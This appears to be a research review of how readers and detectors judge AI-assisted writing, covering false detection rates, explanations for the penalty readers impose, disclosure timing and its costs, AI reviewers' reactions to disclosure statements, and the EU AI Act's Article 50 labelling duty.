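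Tells also go out of date. The favourite words doubled in frequency by early 2024 and have hardly changed since, although the share of .com pages with signs of AI has more than doubled. Newer models may use these words less, or writers may have learned to delete them. Most of the rise in em dashes came after mid-2024. Readers who still look for "delve" may therefore miss a lot of recent AI text.

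Pew's 10% may be too low for the whole web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They used 5.1 million pages in many languages, left out pages with very little text and corrected for AI detectors' errors, including AI text they missed. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most connected ones.

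### How small error rates add up

False suspicion means that readers or a detector attribute a person's unaided writing to AI. It can be common even when mistakes are rare, because human texts often far outnumber AI ones.

Suppose a practised reader goes through 1,000 blog posts, of which a model wrote 100. If she is as good as the average expert in Russell and colleagues' experiments, she correctly suspects 87 of the AI posts and wrongly suspects about 50 of the 900 human ones (5.6%). More than a third of her suspicions (50 of 137) are therefore wrong. The table compares her with an inexperienced reader and with an imaginary detector that catches 99% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

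| Who judges the posts | AI posts suspected (of 100) | Human posts suspected (of 900) | Share of suspicions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced reader | 57 | 465 | 89% |
| Practised reader | 87 | 50 | 37% |
| Detector | 99 | 9 | 8% |

These shares get worse as AI writing gets rarer. If a model had written only 20 of the 1,000 posts, the detector would flag about 20 AI posts and 10 human ones, so a third of its flags would be wrong. If a third of the posts were AI-written, as Pew's figure for recent pages suggests, only about one in nine of the practised reader's suspicions would be wrong.

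The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of texts a person publishes. Isley and colleagues ran Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before they could have made much use of ChatGPT. Depending on the year, it labelled 1.4% to 2.8% of the essays as AI or part AI. But each applicant had written five essays, and 6% to 12% of applicants had at least one with such a label. At most 0.5% of applicants had an essay labelled simply "AI". If errors were independent, a blogger with 50 posts would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag at a false alarm rate of 1%, and about a 5% chance at a rate of 0.1%.

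False suspicion of AI use probably lowers a text's ratings. The more strongly admissions officers suspected AI, the lower they rated an essay, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for its measured quality and for whether GPTZero classed it as AI-written. Each extra point of suspicion on a six-point scale was associated with a rating about 0.12 points lower, also on a six-point scale. This is only a correlation, and officers may have suspected some essays because they were dull in ways the adjustment missed.

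### People wrongly suspected

Second-language writers have had the most reason to worry about being falsely flagged by AI detectors. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English test essays by non-native speakers. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged 18. Many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. The detectors were less likely to flag the essays after AI had revised them.

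Newer detectors seem fairer. Isley and colleagues found no higher rate of false alarms for international applicants to a competitive American master's programme, or for applicants who had taken an English test. But people who apply to such a programme generally write good English, so beginners might still be falsely flagged more often. Translation is also a problem, because the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside what the detector is meant to judge, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). Someone who writes a post in Portuguese and has a model translate it therefore can't expect a meaningful result from Pangram.

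Non-native speakers who use AI for language help can't expect much sympathy from readers. In Dunlop's survey, only 23% said they would respond differently if they knew that a non-native speaker had used AI to translate their own thoughts or help put them into words. Some words supposedly typical of AI were ordinary English for certain writers long before ChatGPT. Furze cites Guardian reporting that Nigerian business English influenced early models' vocabulary, including "delve".

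Professional authors face the same problem with more at stake. In October 2026, the writer Vauhini Vara accused the winner of that year's Caine Prize, an award for African short fiction, of generating his story with an AI model. The accusation is disputed. Emily Bender (2026) uses the case in *Pangram is not an oracle* to discuss what a detector's accuracy means for its result on a single text. The worked example shows that the chance that a flagged author is innocent depends partly on how many authors use AI, which accuracy tests don't measure.

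Some accusations of AI use are mainly complaints about quality. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 reviews with three stars or fewer for 78 Amazon bestsellers. In about 4% of them, the reviewer suspected AI use. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, though that was only 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers had evidence, such as leftover chatbot replies or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. An author can't answer that complaint by showing that she wrote every word.

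### Writing to avoid suspicion

Some people now change their style to avoid being accused of using AI. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that the AI detector of that name is making authors alter their writing, and Hale (2026), in *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI*, describes the same worry among professional content creators. Neither shows how common this is. Two in five Americans say they often use dashes when writing unaided, so avoiding dashes would mean changing a habit for many people.

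Changing their style may slightly help writers avoid being taken for AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection and others didn't. Judges then compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, only four points better than chance.

Keeping old drafts is probably better protection for someone who writes without AI. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions look at drafts and revision histories before accusing anyone, because these show how a text was written, which a detector's score can't. Drafts help when an editor or employer asks for an explanation, but they do little for a blogger, whose suspicious readers have usually left without asking.

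## Why readers mark AI-assisted writers down, and whether this is fading

Readers may hold AI use against a writer for different reasons, whether they are closing a blog post because it sounds like AI, discounting a friend's apology or giving a project to another employee. If Dana only minds how little effort Maya's email took, Maya can put in more effort and still use a model, but that won't help if Dana dislikes anything to do with AI. The reason also affects whether the penalty will fade as more people write with AI.

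### Six explanations

Readers may think the writer made little effort, or that the text no longer expresses what she thinks and feels. They may feel that using AI breaks a social norm, as when a professor uses it to grade essays. They may conclude more broadly that the writer is lazy or can't write. They may also expect AI text to contain mistakes, or simply dislike AI.

All six explanations predict a penalty when a model writes the whole text, so most label experiments can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ more in the cases below. Each entry is a rough guess at how large the penalty would be if that explanation were the only true one.

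| What readers object to | AI proofreading | Human ghostwriter | Human translator | Hours spent directing an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little effort | Small | Large | Small | Small |
| Lost authenticity | Small | Large | Small | Medium |
| A broken norm | Small | Depends on the occasion | None | Depends on the occasion |
| A lazy or less able writer | Small | Large | None, unless the job needs the language | Small for laziness, larger for ability |
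| Likely errors | None | None | None | Small, if the writer checked the text |
| AI itself | Some | None | None | Large |

Comparing AI help with a ghostwriter's is the most useful test, because a ghostwriter can save the writer as much effort as a model does. If readers mind a ghostwriter just as much, their objection isn't specific to AI.

### Help from a person instead of a model

The Lantern, Ohio State University's student newspaper, describes an experiment in which participants wrote to a fictional friend called Taylor in a situation that called for advice, support or birthday wishes. Taylor's reply came with a note saying Taylor had help from AI, from another person or from no one.

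Participants reacted just as badly when their friend Taylor got help with a reply from a member of an online writing community as when Taylor used AI, according to ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend*. In both cases they thought Taylor had made less effort, and those who got the AI-assisted reply were less sure that Taylor liked them as a close friend. Dislike of AI can't explain why they minded the human helper. They may have minded the lack of effort, found the message less authentic, or believed that friends should write their own messages, but the result doesn't show which. A stranger from the internet is an unusual helper, so people might mind less if Taylor's sister had read the draft.

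Reif, Larrick and Soll found a different result at work, where AI users made a worse impression than employees who got other kinds of help. This may be because asking a colleague for help is normal in an office, or because people assume that a model does more of the work than a colleague would. To find out, researchers would have to tell readers exactly how much help was given and vary only whether it came from a person or a model.

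Writers themselves seem to feel that AI text isn't quite theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), people produced postcards from New York in four ways, ranging from writing the text themselves to receiving it from a model. They didn't feel they owned the AI-generated text, but they still declared themselves its authors.

There is less evidence on writers who spend hours directing a model. The survey platform Prolific summarises research by Carney, Riveros and Tully on AI labels on social media, including engagement data from TikTok. The labels reduced engagement mainly because people felt less connected to creators who seemed to have made less effort, and signalling more effort reduced the loss. This favours the effort explanation, although a TikTok post is very different from a letter.

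Readers also seem to distinguish between writers who direct a model and writers who leave the work to it. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), readers thought disclosure more necessary when the writer had let AI take the lead or had put much of its text straight into the final version.

But effort can't be the whole explanation. The British participants in the University of Kent's studies thought worse of AI users even when the users had finished a personal message themselves. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment with fiction, the AI label greatly reduced readers' guesses about writing time but didn't clearly lower their ratings. People probably care more about effort when the text is meant for them personally.

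### What readers think the label means

Readers may mark AI-assisted writers down partly because they overestimate how much the AI did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested this in two preregistered experiments with almost 5,000 people.

In the first experiment, in 2023, Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true, and ChatGPT had worded half of them. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how willing they would be to share it, from 1 to 6. Labelling the ChatGPT headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.17 points on average, compared with 0.56 for labelling false headlines as false. The AI label lowered ratings by about as much when the researchers put it on headlines that people had written.

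Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. The AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, so correctly labeling ChatGPT's headlines roughly cancelled the benefit of their wording, as it seems to in fiction.

The second experiment, in March 2024, involved about 3,000 people in the US and UK. Some saw AI labels with no explanation, while others first learned what "AI-generated" meant.

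| What participants learned about the label | Effect of the label on ratings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No clear effect |
| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No clear effect |

People who got no explanation reacted much like those who learned that AI had done everything. The penalty nearly disappeared when a journalist was in charge, even though the label still mentioned AI. This is good evidence that simple dislike of AI is not the main cause.

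The explanations may work less well in practice. Participants had to answer a question about the definition and then read it again, which people scrolling through Facebook are unlikely to do. The headlines also had no named author, so readers had no writer to judge as lazy or insincere. A clear explanation might remove most of the penalty for a news item but much less of it for a love letter.

Some of the news results fit the idea that readers expect mistakes. Altay and Gilardi describe work by Toff and Simon in which an AI label made news articles seem less trustworthy, but the effect was much smaller when readers also saw the AI's sources. Other results fit it poorly. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), an experiment with 599 Swiss participants, concluded that the quality people see in AI news doesn't explain whether they want to read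 more of it. *LLM or Human?* describes a study by Rae in which an AI label didn't change trust in the quality of the text but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label didn't clearly make text less persuasive, though they had called the AI an expert.

Later research supports the main finding on wording. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". This research compared different labels, whereas Altay and Gilardi explained the same label in different ways, so it isn't an exact replication.

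In an experiment by Lin and Zhang with 433 people, an AI label made correct social media posts about science less credible but false ones more credible. Altay and Gilardi had found a similar drop in credibility for true and false headlines. Readers who simply expected mistakes from AI should have doubted both kinds of post, so either something else affected their judgments or Lin and Zhang's result was chance.

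### Different objections to different texts

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of writing in one experiment. The researchers had 261 people in Japan read four texts each and rate the author of each one. They then told the participants that some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, "was generated or edited by AI", highlighted those sentences, and asked for a new rating of the author. In fact, GPT-4o had written all of the texts, and the researchers had picked the highlighted sentences at random.

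The more of a text readers attributed to AI, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable they rated its author. Ratings fell most for social messages, such as a thank-you letter or encouragement for a friend in hospital. On seven-point scales, writers of these messages lost about a third of a point more on trustworthiness and competence, and half a point more on likability, than writers of descriptive texts such as encyclopedia entries.

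AI use reduced writers' perceived competence less for persuasive and imaginative texts than for descriptive ones. Persuasive writers still lost perceived competence on average, although Nakano and colleagues say that AI use "boosted" it.

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. The researchers sorted 929 answers into themes, of which 532 were negative:

| Objection | Social messages | Descriptive texts | All six kinds |
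|---|---|---|---|
| The author seems less credible or expert | 7 | 39 | 144 |
| The style is awkward or mechanical | 21 | 22 | 132 |
| The author made too little effort or gave up control | 10 | 11 | 103 |
| This is the wrong occasion for AI | 29 | 4 | 82 |
| The text has lost its warmth or sincerity | 22 | 7 | 71 |

Readers of social messages mostly complained that the writer seemed insincere or that the occasion was wrong for using AI, while readers of descriptive texts doubted that the author knew the subject. Promising that every fact was checked would therefore answer the main objection to a tutorial but hardly any of the objections to a thank-you letter.

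The largest group of answers, 183, was neutral or positive and described the AI use as appropriate help. About two thirds of these answers were about texts with less than half of the sentences highlighted. Three quarters of the complaints about effort were about texts with at least half highlighted.

People can like an author less without knowing why, so these stated reasons deserve some scepticism. One participant said that a story would have felt shallow without the parts AI had added, but AI had written the whole story. The label may also have prompted many of the 132 complaints about style, since the same people had already rated the same text without knowing about the AI.

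### The average penalty and how much it varies

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and measures how much they differ. The broadest one here, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combines 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to a human (d = −0.21). The studies appeared between 2002 and 2023 and cover subjects such as investment advice, medical algorithms and robots, so they provide fairly little evidence about writing.

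The spread is more striking than the average. *Descriptive Statistics*, the project's online results, gives a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. It runs from −1.20 to 0.78, or from a very large penalty to a nearly large advantage for AI. An average of −0.21 is therefore almost useless for predicting how a particular client will take a particular email. The differences between kinds of study are more helpful:

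| Comparison | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| AI acts mostly on its own | −0.28 |
| AI has a limited role | −0.05 |
| The alternative is a human expert | −0.27 |
| The alternative is a human who isn't an expert | 0.01 |
| Emotional responses | −0.31 |
| Judgements of things like performance or competence | −0.11 |
| The same people respond to both AI and human versions | −0.38 |
| Different people respond to each | −0.19 |

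The small penalty when AI plays a limited role fits Altay and Gilardi's results. The figures for experts suggest that readers may compare AI help with good human writing, which puts people who write poorly at a disadvantage. The last two rows suggest that the penalty may look larger in Nakano and colleagues' study because the same people rated each author twice.

Publication bias could make the average too negative, because journals tend to favor clear effects over null results. The project's online results don't include its checks for this bias. The 16 preregistered experiments on fiction are less prone to it, and they still found a small penalty.

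Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, also say that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the individual comparisons support this only weakly. Effects were somewhat smaller when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 compared with −0.23), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Effects were no smaller in field settings than elsewhere.

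Meta-analyses of news are more relevant. Wang and Huang's *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* combined 30 experiments and found a small loss of credibility. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and also found a small penalty, for both the source and the message. This second penalty was larger when a person had actually written the article. False suspicion may therefore hurt a journalist who worked without AI more than a correct label hurts one who used it, though Altay and Gilardi found no such difference for headlines.

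### Which readers mind most

Readers' attitudes to AI affect their judgments fairly consistently, both in the trust experiments of *The transparency dilemma* and in Todasco and Cesare's work on fiction. In Japan, readers with more AI literacy (skill in using and recognising AI) were also more lenient, although the kind of writing mattered more than literacy did.

A reader's frequent use of AI is a less reliable sign of leniency. Frequent users were more lenient in hiring and slightly more lenient about personal messages, but not consistently more lenient about fiction. The Florida State researchers also found that AI literacy mattered less than they expected.

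The evidence is mixed on how age relates to this bias. *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij in which older people showed more bias against art with an AI label. But in Pew's survey, young adults were harsher about AI paintings than older ones. De Rooij's studies ended in September 2024 and Pew ran its survey in June 2025, so young people may have come to dislike AI art more in between, or they may object more to the idea of AI art than to an actual picture. Zehnle and colleagues found no relationship with age.

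They also found no clear difference between American, European and Asian samples. With only 34 results from Asia, they could easily have missed one.

### Whether the penalty is shrinking

The best evidence for a decline comes from the same meta-analysis. The average effect was −0.42 in 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. For judgements such as competence, the effect went from −0.31 to about zero, while emotional responses remained negative (−0.17). But researchers also changed what they studied, and the results of a 2016 experiment on a medical algorithm and a 2022 experiment on a chatbot can differ for many reasons besides the date. Hardly any of these studies cover the years in which people have written with ChatGPT.

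Ideally, researchers would have repeated the same experiment with similar readers in more recent years. Altay and Gilardi came fairly close. Their label lowered ratings by 0.17 points in 2023 and about 0.1 in 2024, but that difference could easily be chance, and the second experiment used fewer headlines and added British participants. Zhu and Molnar found the same strong reaction to AI-written personal messages in November 2024 and June 2025, but those dates are only seven months apart. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* calls the penalty in fiction "sticky". In spring 2026, Atlassian still found a large penalty for a work email. So there is no good evidence yet that the penalty for AI-assisted writing has fallen since ChatGPT came out, and not much evidence that it hasn't.

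Even a measured decline could be misleading. Many experiments compare an AI label with no label, and readers who see no label may already suspect AI. Suppose, as Zhu and Molnar did, that an unsure reader's rating is a weighted average:

loss from disclosure = (1 − suspected chance of AI) × (rating when human − rating when AI)

In their first experiment, ratings were 1.33 lower when readers knew a writer had used AI than when they knew the writer hadn't. Unsure readers put the chance of AI at about 20%, so disclosure would lower the rating by the remaining 80% of that gap, or about 1.06. If suspicion rose to 60%, disclosure would lower the rating by only 0.53. Readers would mind AI as much as before, but they would already have marked everyone down, including people who wrote unaided. Comparing an AI label with a human label avoids this problem.

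### Getting used to AI, or getting tired of it

People who expect the penalty to fade usually argue that familiarity will make AI use normal. De Rooij compares AI art to photography, which also worried people at first and is now an accepted art form. This argument is strongest if readers object to a broken norm, because norms change once enough people break them. It is weaker if readers object to low effort, because people who use a model every day know how quickly it can write a thank-you note.

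The penalty may also depend on how common AI text is. Dibia discusses the "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrust AI text only when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human text. If nearly everyone used AI, knowing that a writer had used it would reveal little about that writer. Readers might then favor people who write without it. When Nakano and colleagues told participants that a text contained no AI writing, many thought more highly of the author.

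Repetition may instead make AI writing more irritating. Someone who reads the same sentence patterns in ten emails a day may come to hate them, and the Pew count of web pages shows some of these patterns becoming more common. This forecast is plausible, but none of the experiments here tested it by having the same people read AI text week after week.

Being irritated by a style is different from thinking less of the writer, since a reader who is tired of em dashes will be just as annoyed by someone who has used them for thirty years. The penalty also predates chatbot prose. Dibia cites research from before language models in which readers preferred news articles labeled as written by a human to identical articles labeled as written by a computer.

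The two reactions can still combine, because a familiar style often makes readers suspect AI. Suppose that one in ten clients now recognises Maya's AI-assisted emails, and that each of them rates her 0.7 points lower. She loses 0.07 points on average. If that penalty later halves to 0.35 points but four in ten clients recognise the style, her average loss doubles to 0.14 points.

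## Telling readers about AI help, or staying silent

Maya could avoid being caught by telling her clients about the AI herself. But readers also give lower ratings to writers who disclose AI help, so she has to compare telling Dana, saying nothing, and writing the email unaided. The experiments in the earlier sections each measure part of this choice, and a small calculation combines their results.

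### A calculation for the writer

Count Dana's opinion of Maya after an unaided email as 0. Let b be the gain in that opinion if Maya uses AI and Dana never notices, c the loss if Dana finds out, and d the loss if Maya tells her. Let t be the value of the time Maya saves and p the chance of exposure:

value of silence = (1 − p) × b − p × c + t

value of disclosure = t − d

value of unaided writing = 0

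Suppose b is 8, c is 12, d is 6 and t is 2. These numbers are invented, but exposure does more harm than disclosure here because Schilke and Reimann found that pattern at work. Silence is then worth 10 − 20p, and disclosure is worth −4. Silence beats unaided writing if p is below 0.5, and it beats disclosure if p is below 0.7.

| Chance of exposure | Silence | Disclosure | Unaided writing |
|---|---|---|---|
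| 10% | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 40% | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 60% | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 80% | −6 | −4 | 0 |

With these numbers, disclosure is never the best option. If exposure is likely enough that disclosure beats silence, Maya would do even better to write the email herself. Disclosure beats unaided writing only if the time saved is worth more than the loss from disclosing. That is unlikely for a three-sentence email but quite possible for a 40-page report, or for proofreading that Dana would hardly mind.

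The chance of exposure at which silence and disclosure are equally good is:

p = (b + d) / (b + c)

Maya saves the same time whether or not she discloses, so the time saved doesn't affect her choice. The sum b + d is the disclosure penalty that label experiments measure, and b + c is the penalty for exposure. If the exposure penalty is one and a half times the disclosure penalty, silence is better for her until the chance of exposure reaches two in three.

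This makes silence look better than it often is, because writers can easily underestimate both p and c. If Dana discovers that Maya used AI for one email, she will wonder about the previous forty, so being found out hurts Maya more the longer she has kept quiet. Even if Maya writes without AI, Dana could wrongly suspect her of using it.

The calculation also covers only what happens to Maya. It leaves out honesty, rules, and Dana's loss if she relies on a figure nobody checked. If Maya's contract requires her to declare AI use, or Dana asks about it directly, Maya should tell the truth however small p is. Few clients care whether AI corrected the punctuation, so silence about that need not mislead them. But silence does mislead readers who value the words because they think the sender wrote them, as they do with an apology.

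### Readers want disclosure more than writers do

In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Jingchao Fang, Victoria Xiaohan Wen and Mina Lee tested whether people judge the need to disclose AI use differently as readers than as writers. They gave each of 727 US adults a short description of someone writing with AI where no rule forbade it, and randomly assigned them to imagine either reading the text or writing it. Participants then answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

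Writers' odds of saying that disclosure was necessary (the share who said yes divided by the share who said no) were 79.7% lower than readers'. If 60% of readers thought it necessary, about 23% of writers would. But the 79.7% figure describes one case, in which the writer made little effort, gave the AI little direction, couldn't have produced the text alone and used the AI's wording only indirectly. Averaged over all the cases, the published results imply that writers' odds were about half as high as readers', which would mean about 42% of writers in the same example.

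Nearly all of the gap came from cases in which the AI took the lead, where readers most wanted disclosure and writers saw the least need for it. When the writer had a clear plan and steered the model towards it, readers thought disclosure much less necessary, and the two groups roughly agreed. Fang and colleagues suggest that people give themselves too much credit for a good result. Participants got their roles at random, so the gap can't be due to writers being a different kind of person.

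Whether the text was an application, a tutorial or a story made no clear difference. That would be surprising if true, because readers react so differently to AI in different kinds of writing. But each participant gave only one yes-or-no answer, and the data are consistent with the odds for a tutorial being twice those for an application.

Writers may also credit AI less than they would a person. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler and colleagues found that people were more likely to say a text belonged to its ghostwriter if they believed the ghostwriter was human. But they didn't reliably name the human as author either, and the gap between who they thought owned the text and whom they named as its author was larger for human ghostwriters than for AI. The two studies had only 30 and 96 participants, but they suggest that some writers who don't disclose help from AI wouldn't disclose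 help from a person either.

A survey by the nonprofit Trusting News found that 94% of news readers want to know when reporters use AI, according to an article by Luca Cian from UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school. But in experiments with more than 4,000 people, published in 2022, Cian and three colleagues found that the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in a news story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. The two findings are consistent, since people can want information that lowers their trust, just as someone buying a used car asks about past accidents and then offers less. But a news outlet that knows about this effect has a reason not to disclose its use of AI.

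Academic authors seem to reason this way. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often saw disclosure as an honour system because nobody verifies it, and several preferred to describe their AI use vaguely because they worried how readers would react. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers which suggests that some stay silent because they consider their own use appropriate, or because AI use has become normal. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that papers whose wording suggested AI use outnumbered papers that disclosed it by roughly 40 to one in academic journals in early 2025.

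### Disclosing early, late or never

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, is the most direct test of timing. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 US adults four social media posts by the CDC, the main US public health agency, on topics such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some participants saw a badge and caption saying that AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw a statement that it hadn't, and some saw nothing about AI. A final group saw the plain posts and was then told that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to say so. As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had made all the posts without AI.

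Early disclosure lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale and trust in the CDC by only 0.01. Late disclosure lowered trust in the CDC by 0.51 points. Denying AI use did not clearly raise the posts' credibility compared with saying nothing.

For trust in the CDC, the disclosure penalty is 0.01 and the exposure penalty is 0.51. With these values in the formula for p, staying silent would be better only if the chance of exposure were below about 2%. The estimate of 0.01 is uncertain, and if the true disclosure penalty were 0.17, the threshold would rise to a third. Even a threshold of a third is much less favourable to silence than the 70% in Maya's invented example.

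But people had already read and believed the posts by the time they heard about the secrecy. Silence therefore helps an agency that mainly wants people to learn the signs of skin cancer this week, but it is a serious risk for one that needs people to believe it in the next epidemic. Long and colleagues conclude that health agencies should avoid AI for such messages unless its other benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

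They also report that people who saw an early disclosure had 17% lower odds of answering a question about the posts correctly. Since people got about 79% of the questions right, this is a drop of only two or three percentage points. They describe it as learning 17% less, which would be a stronger reason against early disclosure.

These numbers may not apply to individual writers. People already have opinions of the CDC, and one badge is unlikely to change them, whereas JT and the email sender in Atlassian's experiment were strangers. The late group also heard that the AI use had been deliberately concealed. A colleague who finds out by chance may not assume that anyone was hiding it, which would make exposure less damaging.

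### Readers who already suspect AI

Disclosing AI help may do less harm, or even benefit the writer, if readers are already wondering whether AI was used. In *LLM or Human?*, machine learning experts rated research abstracts written by people, generated by a model, or written by people and edited by a model. Experts who knew each abstract's source rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often.

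This is an exception to the usual penalty, but the comparison group was trying to spot AI, so the result is better evidence about suspicious readers than about someone like Dana, who may not be thinking about AI at all. It also conflicts with the experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which, as Dibia notes, disclosure reduced trust whether or not people already suspected AI. The experts may have been more relaxed because AI editing is routine in their field. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, 64% of the papers submitted for 2026 included a statement about AI use, and nearly all of those mentioned editing or polishing.

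### Whether some authors pay more

Requiring all writers to disclose AI help would be unfair if readers penalized some groups more than others for disclosing it. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Penalizing Transparency?* with 1,970 people, who all read the same human-written health news article. The researchers varied the author's photo, name, pronouns and biography to suggest different races (Asian, Black or White) and genders (man, woman or non-binary). About half of the readers also saw a note that AI tools had assisted with the article.

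That line about AI lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the penalty did not clearly differ by race or gender. This is good evidence that the average penalty for such a mild statement is small, but weaker evidence that the penalty is equal across these groups. A rough calculation suggests that the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the penalties for men and women only if it was at least about three times the average penalty. About a fifth of the readers couldn't correctly recall whether they had seen the line.

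In their experiments on work, Reif and colleagues also found no difference by age or gender, but Acar and colleagues did.

Even an equal penalty can affect writers differently, because some gain more from the help. Suppose that disclosure always lowers a text's rating by 14 points compared with leaving it unlabelled, as in Maya's example, but that AI improves a second-language writer's text by 14 points, compared with 8 for Maya's. If he discloses, readers think as well of him as they would have without AI, and he still saves time, so he is better off than if he had written unaided. A strong writer who discloses loses more points than the help added.

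### When the reader is an AI

AI models now read some texts, such as school essays and job applications, before people do. Cheong and colleagues also had two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, rate the health article 2,520 times. Both gave slightly lower ratings when the article disclosed AI help. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors higher than Asian ones, and Qwen rated women higher than men. These differences largely disappeared with the disclosure, so it lowered ratings most for the authors each model had favoured. Both models are now very dated, and their ratings of one article are weak evidence of how other models would treat other texts.

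Leysen and colleagues tested newer models in the autumn of 2026. ICLR requires every submission to include a section on AI use, starting with its 2027 edition. In 150 submissions, the researchers replaced only the text of that section, using statements that ranged from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, then rated the papers from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews. The table compares each statement with the statement of no AI use.

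| What the statement reported | Change in average rating | AI reviewers with a clear drop |
|---|---|---|
| Help with grammar and polishing | −0.07 to +0.13 | 0 of 6 |
| Help with code and editing | −0.03 to +0.09 | 0 of 4 |
| Help with methods and analysis | −0.05 to +0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| An AI agent ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and the authors reviewed each step | −0.48 to +0.03 | 3 of 6 |
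| AI did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 | 6 of 6 |

The null results for assistance are fairly strong, because the data rule out an average drop of more than about 0.2 points. This should reassure authors who only had a model polish their prose. For authors who used an AI agent, the drop could matter. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers by one AI reviewer's ratings, disclosing an agent raised the rejection rate among otherwise accepted papers by 8 to 18 percentage points for the three stricter reviewers. The effect is probably smaller at real conferences, which use several reviewers and a human chair.

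The researchers used only one wording for each level of AI use. Every statement about AI use said the authors took responsibility for the paper, except the one saying AI did everything. That omission may explain part of the large drop.

Leysen and colleagues call the drop in ratings for agents a bias, because the AI reviewers marked the work down without checking any code or data. That seems right for a reviewer, whose job is to examine the work. An ordinary reader who can't check the experiments has more reason to treat the disclosure as a warning. Either way, authors have an incentive to understate what the AI did. Leysen and colleagues themselves disclosed that Claude helped to design their experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text.

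Nobody seems to have tested how statements disclosing AI help affect human reviewers of scientific papers. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could still require a statement but hide it from AI reviewers. Researchers would then be penalized less for being honest, and conferences would still have the information.

### What European law requires

The law sometimes requires writers to disclose AI help. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the current wording of the rule in the European Union's AI Act. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI was involved. Text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

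The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a July amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not this duty. Breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

Most of the writing in the earlier sections falls outside the rule. According to the European Commission (2026), private letters, professional correspondence and internal company documents don't count as published, and AI-generated fantasy novels don't count as informing the public. In one of its examples, which is close to Maya's work, a consultant who uses AI to alter advice for a client doesn't need to label the advice. Priya's post about the town-centre charge addresses the public on a political question, but she wrote it as a private person, and the Commission's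 Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, says the Act doesn't cover personal use.

The exception for human review applies only if someone with relevant knowledge has examined the substance of the text, including its facts. A spelling or grammar check isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. A self-published, AI-generated book on climate change would need a label if no competent person had reviewed it, but a newspaper article that AI drafted and an editor properly checked would not.

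The law therefore requires less than many readers want. In YouGov's British poll, 80% wanted journalists to disclose an AI-written article even if a human had edited it. A newspaper can legally stay silent about such an article but could disappoint most of those readers if they find out.

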